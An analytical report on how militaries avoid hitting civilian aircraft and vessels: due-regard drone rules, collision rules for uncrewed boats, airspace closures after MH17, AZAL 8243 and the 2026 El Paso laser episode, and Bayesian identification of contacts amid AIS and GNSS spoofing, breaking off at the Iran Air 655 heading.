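The United States has written down what its own crews must do. In the Department of Defense's *Use of International Airspace by U.S. Military Aircraft* (2015), the commander of an aircraft that leaves the civil procedures must normally meet at least one of these conditions:

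| Condition | Crewed aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | The crew can see other traffic | The commander or an observer must also watch the surrounding airspace continuously and directly |
| Poor visibility, temporarily | The commander must judge the risk to others acceptable | The same, but only on flights that have such an observer |
| Outside surveillance | A ground station, ship or aircraft watches the airspace and talks to the commander | The same |
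| Equipment on board | Radar good enough to keep the aircraft clear of others | A separation system that a military department has certified |

The first two conditions depend on a person watching the sky around the drone, which no observer can do when it flies hundreds of miles from its base. Such a drone has to rely on outside surveillance or its own equipment.

Outside surveillance can't prevent a collision if the station loses radio contact with the drone's commander, or the commander loses contact with the drone. The drone then has to avoid other aircraft by itself. For that, the instruction requires a certified system "sufficient to provide separation", but it doesn't specify a distance or how reliably the system must detect a small aircraft with no transponder, so how well this works depends on how strict the certifying service is.

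The same instruction requires commanders to choose weapons-firing areas clear of ocean air routes and known traffic, unless they can establish that aircraft are above the highest point of the missile's path. In war, emergencies or self-defence, they may suspend these procedures only as far as military necessity requires, and must still try to minimise the hazard to others.

Britain recently made its rules for drones less restrictive, at least on paper. Inside British territorial airspace, a drone beyond its operator's sight must have approved equipment to detect and avoid other aircraft, fly in segregated airspace, which keeps other traffic out, or fly in controlled airspace with the informed consent of air traffic control. The Military Aviation Authority's manual had also called for segregated airspace on due-regard flights outside territorial airspace. In *Operating Uncrewed Air Systems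 Outside of UK Territorial Airspace* (2026), the authority called this a mistake and removed it with immediate effect. A senior responsible officer or operational commander must approve flights under due regard, and collision risk must be tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

The correction is reasonable, since the Royal Navy cannot reserve airspace everywhere it takes a drone. But segregation was the only precaution that did not depend on a person seeing other aircraft or on a working sensor. The amendment leaves more to the approving officer's judgement, because it does not replace segregation with a list of conditions like the American one.

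The United Arab Emirates describes how this looks to controllers in *Due Regard Operations, Awareness and Associated Regulations* (2021). Part of its flight information region lies over international waters, where drones and other military aircraft fly with due regard among airliners lining up to land at several major airports. Most of these military flights use transponders and talk to controllers, but some do neither. Controllers may see such a drone only now and then, on a single radar, moving at little more than 50 knots. They have no flight plan for it and cannot call it, so they cannot be sure of keeping airliners clear of it.

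The Emirati officials gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how often this happens. But their argument about incentives is convincing. A pilot who ignores other traffic may die in a collision, while a drone operator will not. They wanted all due-regard flights in busy airspace to give advance notice, use a transponder that reports altitude, and keep in radio contact.

A patrol drone could do all three with little downside, but a spy drone could not, and its owner has a legal right to keep quiet over the high seas. As a compromise, the military could tell controllers only which block of airspace to avoid for the next hour, which would reveal much less than a live position.

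### Collision rules for boats without a crew

The *International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972) set the rules ships follow to avoid each other, and they apply to warships too. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other available means. Its drafters had sailors in mind, and on a strict reading a boat with nobody on board breaks the rule as soon as it leaves harbour. More generous readings allow cameras and microphones, monitored either by a person ashore or by software. Navies that operate uncrewed boats need one of these readings. The rule is meant to ensure that the situation and the risk of collision are assessed in time, so navies have a decent argument if the equipment does this as well as a sailor would.

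An uncrewed patrol boat doing 30 knots on a clear night might detect, by camera, a slow fishing boat one mile ahead and slightly to the right that is not broadcasting on AIS. The patrol boat has about two minutes before it reaches the fishing boat. It first has to check whether the fishing boat's compass bearing is changing. If the bearing stays almost the same while the distance shrinks, the boats are on course to collide.

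The patrol boat then has to work out who gives way. When two power-driven vessels are on crossing courses, the one that has the other on its right must give way. But a power-driven vessel must keep clear of a boat whose nets or trawls make it hard to manoeuvre, whichever side the fishing boat is on. At night the patrol boat has to recognise such a boat by its lights, which are green over white for a trawler and red over white for a boat using other fishing gear. It should then turn early, and far enough for the fishermen to notice. If the patrol boat has priority over another vessel, it must hold its course and speed, but it still has to act if the other vessel fails to give way. In fog it must also hear and make sound signals.

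A boat therefore has to identify contacts even when it will not fire on them, and it has to sort them into different classes from those a weapon uses. Software that can tell a fishing boat from an attack boat may still not detect that the fishing boat has its nets out. Having no crew does not give a boat the priority that the rules grant a vessel "not under command", because that term describes a vessel that exceptional circumstances, such as engine failure, have left unable to manoeuvre.

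We have learned little from tests so far about encounters like this. In 2021 the Pentagon said that an experimental vessel named Nomad had travelled 4,421 nautical miles, 98% of them in autonomous mode. That is good evidence that the machinery and navigation work. But most of an ocean voyage is through empty water, so the number of difficult crossings with other ships would be more informative than the number of miles.

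Trials have also exposed failures. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a US Navy test off California in which one uncrewed boat stalled and another ran into it and jumped over its deck. One boat was made by Saronic and the other by BlackSea. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Trials are meant to find such faults, but stopping for a stationary boat is among the easiest cases the navigation rules cover.

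Human lookouts are not a very high standard for autonomous systems to beat. In 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald had lookouts only on its left side when it collided off Japan with a container ship approaching from the right. Seven of the destroyer's sailors drowned.

### MH17 and a closure by height

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The courts have dealt with who was responsible for the missile, but there is also the question of why civilian traffic was not kept away from the military activity.

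Ukraine closed the airspace below 26,000 feet in early June and raised the limit to 32,000 feet on 14 July. MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet, in open airspace 1,000 feet above the limit.

ICAO's 1990 manual recommends closing airspace by height where possible. This works well for a planned exercise, because the military knows how high its own shells and missiles can go. It also made some sense in June, when the known threat was shoulder-fired missiles. But the margin was small, because such missiles can reach more than 25,000 feet, according to ICAO's *Risk Assessment Manual for Civil Aircraft Operations Over or Near Conflict Zones* (2023).

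The decision of 14 July to close another 6,000 feet of airspace is much harder to defend. That day a Ukrainian military transport plane was shot down at around 21,000 feet, by a weapon that Ukrainian officials said was more powerful than a shoulder-fired missile. The next class up includes the Buk, which can reach well above any airliner's cruising height. The extra 6,000 feet may have kept airliners further from Ukraine's own military aircraft, which were drawing the fire, but it gave no protection against a missile of that class.

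The Dutch Safety Board, which investigated the crash, concluded in 2015 that Ukraine had had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely. It counted 160 flights across the area that day before the authorities closed it. A few airlines had avoided the area on their own initiative, and the others could have done the same. But Ukraine's notices gave a height limit without explaining the danger, and a Russian notice for the neighbouring region gave two different upper limits. An airline planner reading these would probably have thought 33,000 feet was safe.

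Notice and planning both failed, but the critical failure was in deciding how much airspace to close. The 1990 manual makes the fighting forces responsible for starting coordination, and makes the state that provides air traffic services responsible for safety even if those forces don't start it. That rule is sensible, because whoever brought a Buk into eastern Ukraine was never going to tell Kyiv. The Ukrainian authorities had to decide with partial information, and they waited for more information than they were likely to get.

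To address the information problem, ICAO launched a public website in 2015 where states could post warnings about conflict zones. States posted less and less, and by the end of 2017 ICAO had abandoned both the website and the collection of links that briefly replaced it. Airlines told ICAO they were getting adequate information through notices and other channels. That may be true of most conflicts, but notices cover only the dangers that some government is willing to admit.

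### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Embraer 190 of Azerbaijan Airlines flew from Baku to Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The crew lost satellite navigation, failed to land in fog, and decided to turn back. Fragments from an air-defence missile then damaged the aircraft. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea with barely working controls, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

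Vladimir Putin apologised three days later without admitting that Russia had hit the aircraft. In October 2025 he said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, and cited a Ukrainian drone and technical faults in the air-defence system as causes. Russia acknowledged its role again in 2026.

Russia has a procedure for this situation, a plan called "Carpet", under which controllers order every aircraft to leave an area or land at once. The head of the Russian aviation agency said soon after the crash that the plan had been in force around Grozny. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said that controllers had announced it only after the missile strike, which would have been too late to protect this flight.

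Even a prompt order would not have been enough by itself, because closing an area keeps new traffic out but aircraft already inside need time to leave. At 250 knots, an airliner takes about seven minutes to fly 30 nautical miles. During that time, the missile crews have to know it is there and hold their fire around it, which is what the direct line is for. The controllers at Grozny knew which aircraft they were talking to and roughly where it was, but that information either did not reach the people firing or did not stop them.

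An automated system could make the same mistake faster. If its software classifies every contact remaining in closed airspace as hostile, airliners still leaving as ordered would be at the greatest risk.

### El Paso and Fort Hancock

Late on 10 February 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all flights up to 18,000 feet around El Paso, Texas. The order was supposed to last ten days, but the FAA lifted it after about eight hours, according to Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*.

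A 20-kilowatt anti-drone laser seems to have triggered the El Paso airspace closure, which the administration blamed on a Mexican cartel's drone. The Pentagon had lent the laser to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose officers fired it near Fort Bliss, an army base beside the airport. The Texas Tribune (2026) cites a person familiar with the events who said that nobody had coordinated the laser's use with the FAA. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reports that the target was apparently a party balloon, though Fortune (2026) reports that the laser hit nothing.

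FAA and Pentagon officials planned to meet on 20 February to discuss the laser's possible risks to civilian traffic and how to reduce them, but the Pentagon wanted to use it sooner. The FAA's order would have expired on 21 February, the day after the meeting, so it looks as though officials wanted to keep aircraft away until they had answers.

The two sides still disagree about what the law requires. Mark Ditlevson, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that the military must coordinate with the FAA but does not need its approval, and that it had been sharing technical data for 14 months. He also said the Pentagon had notified the FAA before the firing. Senator Tim Kaine replied that this notice reportedly came minutes beforehand, according to Roll Call's *Senators question Pentagon official over El Paso airspace closure* (2026). Senator Tammy Duckworth pointed out that the same statute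 requires a joint assessment of the risk to airspace before the military uses such weapons. According to Duckworth's office, the FAA said it had never received the data it needed for that assessment.

Coordination is supposed to produce an arrangement that both sides know about in time to warn pilots. A message a few minutes before firing cannot do that, though Ditlevson may be right about approval. The FAA could not switch off the laser, so it stopped the traffic, which is roughly what ICAO's manual advises when talks fail. It did this badly, without warning the city, the airport or the hospitals, and medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

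On 26 February, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles to the south-east, used the same type of laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to CBP. The FAA then closed more airspace. According to FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*, a preliminary internal Pentagon report found that CBP had not told the military it was flying there. An agreement with the FAA about the laser's safety would not have prevented the shootdown. The soldiers needed a list of friendly flights, which the military and CBP were not sharing even though they had just been sharing a weapon.

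In March the FAA and the Pentagon tested the laser at White Sands in New Mexico, partly by firing it at the fuselage of a Boeing 767. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that such systems "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft" and that it had signed a safety agreement with the Pentagon. Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026) reports that the tests showed that the laser's automatic shutoff reliably prevents unsafe firing, and that the beam could not cause catastrophic damage to an aircraft even if the shutoff failed.

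According to AV, the manufacturer, the shutoff runs a series of checks when the operator presses the button, including whether the laser is pointing away from protected zones, whether it has locked onto a target, and whether its subsystems are working. If any check fails, the laser does not fire. This is a good design for keeping a beam off an airliner, but none of the checks AV lists determines whether the target is hostile. No one has reported a malfunction in the laser at Fort Hancock.

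Demirjian points out in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace* that the FAA's statement also did not make clear whether the laser is safe in itself or only under the conditions in which the military uses it. The difference matters because the Pentagon has considered putting one at Fort McNair in Washington, where air traffic is far heavier than in the Texas desert.

Nobody has yet published a full official account of the February decisions. In March, Duckworth asked three inspectors general to investigate. In June, a House committee passed amendments that would require the Pentagon to report on the El Paso closure and on its coordination with other agencies, according to Lopez (2026) in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*.

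The laser has meanwhile become routine. By September the military claimed 11 kills on the border and a 75% fall in drone activity, according to Ryan's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (2026), but we cannot tell from the number of kills how many of the aircraft were hostile. In November five federal departments signed a memorandum setting up a joint process for evaluating counter-drone weapons, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). Singsit's *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (2026) specifies that the evaluation comes before deployment, as it should have in February.

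### How early to close

A rough calculation shows why closing airspace early is usually worth it in a war. Suppose that closing a region costs airlines, passengers and the state $2 million a day, and that losing an airliner with 150 people on board counts as a $2 billion loss. This values each life at about $13 million, close to the figure US transport officials use. On these figures, closing is worthwhile if the chance of losing an airliner that day is above one in 1,000. Nobody can estimate such a probability precisely. But in July 2014, when missiles were bringing down military aircraft over eastern Ukraine and 160 airliners crossed the area in part of a day, it would have been hard to argue that the risk was lower.

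By the same reasoning, the El Paso closure is harder to justify. If the White Sands results are right, the laser was very unlikely to bring down an airliner, while the airport handles about 100 flights a day. However, the FAA did not have those results in February. Holding the meeting first would have avoided some of the disruption.

Closures also shift risk elsewhere. Airliners that avoid one country crowd into the neighboring corridor, and a patient may die because an air ambulance was diverted. These harms are usually much smaller than the loss of an airliner, and planners can reduce them by preparing alternative routes in advance.

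States have other reasons to delay closing their airspace, which have little to do with passengers. Closure loses them the fees that airlines pay to cross it. It can also look like an admission that they have lost control of their territory, or warn an enemy that an attack is coming. The people who know about the missiles often work in a different organisation from those who can close the airspace, and may not want to share what they know. In January 2020, Iran kept its civilian airspace open while its air defences were on alert for an American counter-attack, and they shot down Flight PS752.

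In 2021 the Dutch Safety Board recommended that risk assessments follow the precautionary principle, that is, act on a serious danger without waiting for proof. Applied literally, this would close a lot of airspace, because ICAO's 2023 definition of a conflict zone includes areas where armed parties are only in a "heightened state of tensions". Parts of the Gulf, for example, could stay closed for years.

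A more practical approach would be for states to agree in advance on a few events that automatically close airspace. These could include the loss of any aircraft flying above the reach of shoulder-fired missiles, credible reports of a longer-range missile when it is unclear who controls it, or an order putting air defences on alert for incoming drones. The closure could last a few hours at first and renew automatically unless officials with access to the military intelligence agree to lift it. If the Ukrainian authorities believed their own officials' account of the weapon used on 14 July 2014, a rule about longer-range missiles would have completely closed the airspace over eastern Ukraine that day, three days before MH17 was shot down there.

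## How a contact is identified

Closing airspace and rerouting traffic reduce the number of civilian contacts near a warship or missile battery, but seldom to zero, so the crew still has to identify each remaining contact. The contact itself transmits some of the evidence, such as an IFF reply, a transponder code, or an ADS-B or AIS broadcast. The crew can measure or look up the rest without the contact's help, including its speed, its radar echo and any matching flight plan.

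### What contacts transmit

IFF is the best way to recognise a friend at long range. If friendly aircraft answer correctly 95% of the time, and any other aircraft appears to do so once in 1,000 attempts, a friend is 950 times as likely as any other aircraft to appear to answer correctly.

An IFF answer can confirm a friend, but a missing answer is much less informative. It makes the contact less likely to be a friend, because friends fail to answer only 5% of the time. But airliners and enemy fighters each fail to answer 99.9% of the time, so silence doesn't help tell them apart. A crew that gets no answer has mostly ruled out friendly aircraft, and over a busy strait nearly all other aircraft are civilian.

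Friendly aircraft sometimes go unrecognised too. In March 2026 friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait, though their crews survived. The US military first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, and unnamed officials later blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) mentions wrong IFF codes or a malfunction as possible causes, but adds that a failed IFF check is not enough reason to fire. Western militaries normally expect pilots to go and look at aircraft they cannot identify by other means.

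A civil transponder helps distinguish airliners from enemy aircraft, because airliners have to carry one. A ship's crew can compare the transponder's four-digit code with a list of expected flights. A pilot whose radio has failed can set the code to 7600, so a crew that reads it knows why nobody is answering their calls. However, military aircraft carry civil transponders too, and nothing in the reply proves who sent it.

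ADS-B and AIS broadcasts contain more detail, but people enter some of it by hand. In March 2026 some ships leaving the Hormuz area broadcast messages such as "China Owner and All Crew" in the AIS destination field, according to *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, a press release from the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global. The crews presumably hoped that nobody would want to attack a Chinese ship. Many of the messages may have been true, but they are weak evidence because any captain can type the same words.

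### What the crew can check for itself

If a contact leaves a civilian airport on time, joins a published airway and climbs as an airliner would, it is very probably an airliner. A contact that does none of this may still be an airliner, because delays, storms and airspace closures force airliners off their planned times and routes. The departure airport may also be weak evidence, since airliners and military jets often share one.

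The strength of a radar echo gives a rough idea of a contact's size, but it changes with the contact's angle to the radar. Some radars can also detect the flicker that spinning engine blades add to the echo and match it to a type of engine. The engine type can distinguish an airliner from most fighters, but not from a military aircraft built on an airliner's airframe, such as the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft, a modified Boeing 737.

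Warships also listen for a contact's own radar. A radar designed to aim missiles is strong evidence of a warplane or warship, because airliners and tankers don't have one. Detecting no such radar is only weak evidence that a contact is civilian, since an attacker can leave it switched off. Detecting a navigation radar is also weak evidence, because many warships use the same ones as merchant ships. A single receiver usually gives the direction of a signal but not its distance. If an airliner and a fighter lie in the same direction, the crew may attribute the fighter's radar to the airliner.

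A camera can give the most reliable identification, because it can show an airline's livery or a boat's fishing nets. But cloud, haze and darkness shorten its range, and software that labels the images makes errors. If a fighter or helicopter is available, its crew can inspect the contact more closely, but this takes time.

A big advantage of behaviour as evidence is that the ship can measure it with its own radar, without relying on a signal the contact could switch off. Supersonic speed rules out any airliner now in service. Most other behaviour is ambiguous. Fishermen, for example, sometimes steer straight at a ship to keep it away from their nets.

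### How a signal misleads

A missing signal is less suspicious when many civilians nearby are also silent. On 21 April 2026 Windward, a shipping intelligence company, identified 296 vessels off Bandar Abbas, and only 74 of them were transmitting on AIS, according to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026). If all 296 were civilian and 95% of hostile boats keep silent, a hostile boat would be only about 1.3 times as likely to be silent as a civilian one. In a port where 5% of civilian vessels are silent, it would be 19 times as likely. Some of the 296 were probably military, so the share of civilian vessels that were silent may be a little lower, but treating silence as suspicious would still be close to useless there.

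A signal can also be false, even if everyone on board is honest. Jamming leaves a satellite-navigation receiver without a position, and spoofing gives it a wrong one. An experienced crew will notice when the screen puts the ship on land, and can navigate by radar and binoculars instead. But the ship's AIS takes its position from the same receiver, so other ships still see the false location, as Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*.

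False AIS positions can make ships appear hostile. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in March 2026 ships off Ras Al Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz when they were not. A warship's crew relying on AIS would have seen a group of vessels closing on the strait. *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), from the shipowners' association BIMCO, warns that attackers have also placed fake AIS contacts near ships' course lines to make the ships turn or change speed. It recommends giving priority to what the crew can see and what radar shows, which is also good advice for a warship.

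Other signals were once correct but are now out of date. An aircraft may still have yesterday's IFF code, or a controller may have changed its route since the ship received the flight plan. Satellite-navigation faults can also outlast the interference that caused them. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from IATA, the airline trade association, found that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers 225 nautical miles in 30 minutes. Workshop slides from ICAO (2026) describe 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. When they reached oceanic airspace on the far side of Europe, about 10% were still broadcasting the lowest integrity value, which means that the reported position carries no guarantee of accuracy.

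Finally, a correct signal can end up on the wrong track. The ship's computer decides which radar contact a broadcast belongs to mainly by comparing positions. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a system in which an AIS broadcast that matches no existing track starts a new one. If spoofing shifts a tanker's AIS position by five miles, the display will show a named tanker where there is no ship and an unnamed, apparently silent vessel where the tanker really is. The crew may find that silence suspicious even though the tanker's AIS is transmitting normally. If the false position falls on an attack boat, the boat may get the tanker's name. People can make the same kind of mistake without any interference, as happened on the Vincennes in 1988 through a confusion over track numbers.

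### Interference in 2025 and 2026

IATA's flight-data programme recorded 28 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 40 in 2023, 56 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57 in 2025. These figures come from aircraft recordings, so they do not depend on pilots filing reports. They suggest that the rate levelled off in 2025 at about twice its 2021 level.

But the programme does not yet measure spoofing, which seems to have grown faster. Compared with 2023, reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193%, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) cites a count by Europe's aviation safety agency of about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. The foundation campaigns on this issue, so some scepticism is reasonable.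 However, according to the ICAO slides, pilots report between 2.6% and 8.1% of incidents, which would make the true number 12 to 38 times the number they report.

At sea, most of the recent figures come from companies that sell tracking services. Windward counted an average of 972 ships a day affected by interference around the Strait of Hormuz in mid-June 2025. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company's count passed 1,100 on 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A week later Windward put it above 1,650. In November, *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) still gave a figure of up to 1,000 ships a day. Warships in the area should therefore treat interference as normal.

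The companies differ on how much interference there is. Hunt reports that Lloyd's List Intelligence logged 1,735 events on 655 vessels between the start of the war and 3 March, each typically lasting three to four hours. Pole Star Global found suspicious positions on 231 of the 3,396 vessels it tracked from 5 March, including a tanker that appeared to be travelling at 102 knots. The companies probably define an affected ship differently, so trends in one company's data are more informative than comparisons between companies.

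The best independent measurement comes from *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), which analysed AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025. The study looked for impossible movement, such as ships crossing land or exceeding 60 knots, and then checked whether many ships in the same area showed it at the same time. A single ship's position may jump because its transponder is faulty or its crew is lying, but when fifty ships jump together, the cause is almost certainly outside the ships. The study found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One hotspot was in the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the war.

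*Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) proposes a similar method for aircraft, which identifies interference from abrupt inconsistencies in the positions they report. Planners could use maps of this kind to decide in advance where crews should give broadcasts less weight. The maps are less useful during an encounter, when a crew may have only seven minutes, because Raymaker and colleagues ignored deviations of less than 5 kilometres and required the anomalies to dominate a half-hour window.

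Interference disrupts identification less in the air than at sea. A civil transponder answers radar with an altitude based on air pressure, and the radar measures the aircraft's position directly, so neither needs satellites. Ships have no equivalent in common use, so if AIS is unreliable, the crew has only radar, cameras and the radio.

### Combining the evidence

Each of these signs is inconclusive, so a crew has to combine several. Bayes' rule gives the correct way to do this, and it is easiest to use with odds:

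odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, the share of all contacts in the area that are hostile. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the contact is hostile than if it is civilian. The ratios for several signs can be multiplied together if the signs are independent, meaning that civilian contacts that show one sign are no more likely than other civilian contacts to show the next, and the same holds among hostile contacts.

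Suppose that one contact in 1,000 is hostile, and that an aircraft shows three suspicious signs. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Sign | Probability if hostile | Probability if civilian | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transponder reply | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 |
| Closing course | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| No answer by radio | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 |

The odds that the aircraft is hostile start at 1 to 999. The three ratios multiply to about 677, which raises the odds to 677 to 999, a probability of 677 / (677 + 999), or about 40%. The aircraft is still more likely to be civilian, even though all three signs point to an attacker.

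Counting aircraft gives the same answer. Of 100,000 contacts, 100 are hostile, and about 81 of those show all three signs. The other 99,900 are civilian, and about 120 of those show all three. A crew that sees all three signs is looking at one of these 201 aircraft, of which about 81 are hostile.

This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, but often they are not. One electrical fault can disable both an airliner's transponder and its radio, so a civilian aircraft that gives no transponder reply is much more likely than others to be silent on the radio. For such an aircraft, the 0.30 in the table might become 0.80. The ratio for radio silence would then fall from 3.2 to about 1.2, and the chance of hostility would fall to about 20%. A crew that treats the two silences as separate evidence may count the same fault twice and overestimate the chance that the aircraft is hostile.

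The base rate, meaning the share of contacts that are hostile, matters just as much. The original three signs imply an 87% chance of hostility if one contact in 100 is hostile, but only 6% if one in 10,000 is. An intelligence warning raises the expected base rate, so it can lead a crew to reclassify a probable airliner as a probable attacker with no new information about the aircraft itself. This is reasonable if the warning is accurate, but crews need to know how much of their suspicion comes from the warning.

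### How sure a crew would have to be

The same approach can give a threshold for firing. Let p be the chance that the contact is hostile, L(wrong) the loss from firing at a civilian contact, and L(miss) the loss from failing to fire at a hostile one. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L(wrong), and holding fire has an expected loss of p × L(miss). Firing is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which happens when

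p > L(wrong) / (L(wrong) + L(miss))

Suppose the contact is either an airliner with 290 people on board, as on Iran Air Flight 655, or an attacker that would kill 30 sailors. The threshold for firing is then a probability of 290 / 320, or about 91%, that the contact is an attacker, so the crew should not fire at 40% or 20%. To get from 40% to 91%, they would need another independent piece of evidence that is about 14 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a civilian.

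The formula shows that "more likely than not" is far too low a standard for an airliner, but it has serious gaps as a rule for firing, the biggest of which is legal. A crew that fired whenever the chance of hostility was exactly 91% would hit a civilian aircraft about once in every eleven shots, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to presume in cases of doubt that an airliner is civilian. The results are even worse for small craft. If the contact might be a light aircraft with two people on board, the threshold is 2 / 32, so a crew following the formula would fire at a 6% chance of hostility, which is unacceptable. The rules therefore need a minimum level of certainty, however few people a mistake would kill.

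The inputs are also uncertain. In the example, 2% of civilian aircraft give no transponder reply. If the true figure is 1%, the chance that the contact is hostile is 58% instead of 40%, and if it is 5%, the chance is 21%. Nobody is likely to know this figure so precisely in the first days of a war, when airliners are diverting and pilots are switching equipment off. Displaying "40%" without a range would give a false impression of accuracy.

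The formula also holds only if the crew must decide now. Suppose that one more minute would let a fighter pilot see the aircraft and identify it. Waiting does no harm if the aircraft is civilian. If it is hostile, waiting gives the attacker a better chance, which might raise the expected number of sailors killed by 8. Firing immediately is then better only if 290 × (1 − p) is less than 8 × p, so p must be above 97%. Waiting becomes less valuable as the contact gets closer, and it has no value if another look would not change the decision.

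### NATO's standard for combining evidence

NATO has a standard for doing this in software, STANAG 4162, also known as the Identification Data Combining Process. Little of it is public. The sales page for NATO's *STANAG 4162* (2009) lists the chapters and marks that edition as superseded. The best public descriptions are by engineers who have built systems around the standard. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, tested a prototype based on a draft in a German air-defence centre, and presented their account at a symposium in 2000. Bodenmüller, of Airbus, described naval and ground-based versions in 2018. As they describe it, the process works roughly like this:

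1. Each source makes a declaration about a track, such as "AIS received" or "AIS not received".
2. A table for that source converts the declaration into probabilities, which show how often the source would make it for each kind of object.
3. The software translates these into common classes, such as enemy military or non-aligned civilian, and warns the operator if two sources strongly disagree.
4. It multiplies the probabilities from all the sources and applies Bayes' rule, using a base rate that the standard calls the force mix ratio.
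5. It weighs each possible label, such as neutral, suspect or hostile, by the losses that would follow if the label were wrong, and recommends the one with the lowest expected loss.

The last step is a more general version of the firing threshold, but its output is a label, not an order to shoot. A simplified loss table for the aircraft with a 40% chance of being hostile might look like this, again with invented numbers.

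| Label | Loss if civilian | Loss if hostile | Expected loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 290 | 0 | 174 |
| Suspect | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Neutral | 0 | 30 | 12 |

The software would recommend "suspect", which is sensible because the crew can then keep investigating. Commanders can prepare different loss tables for situations such as a rise in the alert state from peace to tension or a contact entering a self-defence zone. A change of table can therefore change a contact's label from "suspect" to "hostile". If a higher alert state also leads staff to raise the force mix ratio, it affects the label twice. Both changes may be justified, but an officer looking at the display would not see either of them.

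Bodenmüller points out that when ships exchange only their final identifications over a data link, the receiving crew cannot tell what those identifications are based on. The standard's designers prefer units to exchange the probabilities from each source before anyone has interpreted them, which keeps the uncertainty visible. Stroscher and Schneider add that the base rate should enter the calculation only once. Otherwise two ships could each apply it and then treat the other's conclusion as new evidence.

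Sharing does not remove the problem of dependence. In the published descriptions, the software multiplies the probabilities from different sources and from several sensors of the same type. Stroscher and Schneider justify this by assuming independence. If a second ship also gets no transponder reply from the aircraft in the example because the transponder is broken, the second ship's result adds no information. But if the software multiplies by 47.5 again, the calculated chance that the aircraft is hostile rises from 40% to 97%, which is above the firing threshold. NATO's 2009 edition has a chapter on "fusion options regarding dependencies", so the drafters evidently knew about the issue. How well current systems handle it is not public.

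The system that Bodenmüller describes looks weak in its treatment of AIS. On a ship with no intelligence database, it takes a vessel's country from three digits of the vessel's AIS identity number and looks up whether that country is friendly. If it has no other record of the vessel, it uses the ship type in the broadcast to decide whether the vessel is civilian or military. A tanker's flag is often a poor guide to its owner or cargo, and the crew can change the broadcast ship type. The software checks broadcasts for plausibility and alerts the operator, who can discard the data or mark the vessel as a spoofing target. But in waters where a thousand ships a day have false positions, an operator could get more alerts than he can examine.

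The tables also have to match reality. Stroscher and Schneider found that live data did not behave as the specifications suggested, and that setting the parameters well required intensive testing. They reported that imprecise starting probabilities caused no problem as long as the sensors were well understood, but they published no error rates. Bodenmüller says the results met operators' expectations and that secrecy prevented him from publishing data. Neither paper lets an outsider estimate how often the process would label an airliner hostile.

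## Cases in which air defences mistook an aircraft

No published test shows how often a crew or its software labels an airliner hostile, so most of the public evidence comes from investigations of mistaken shootdowns. Official reports on three cases are detailed enough to compare what the sensors recorded with what people believed. On the USS Vincennes in 1988, the crew misreported correct data. In Kuwait in 2003, software classified a British jet as a missile, and the crew believed it. Near Tehran in 2020, every bearing on a missile launcher's radar was off by more than 100 degrees.

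### Iran Air 655

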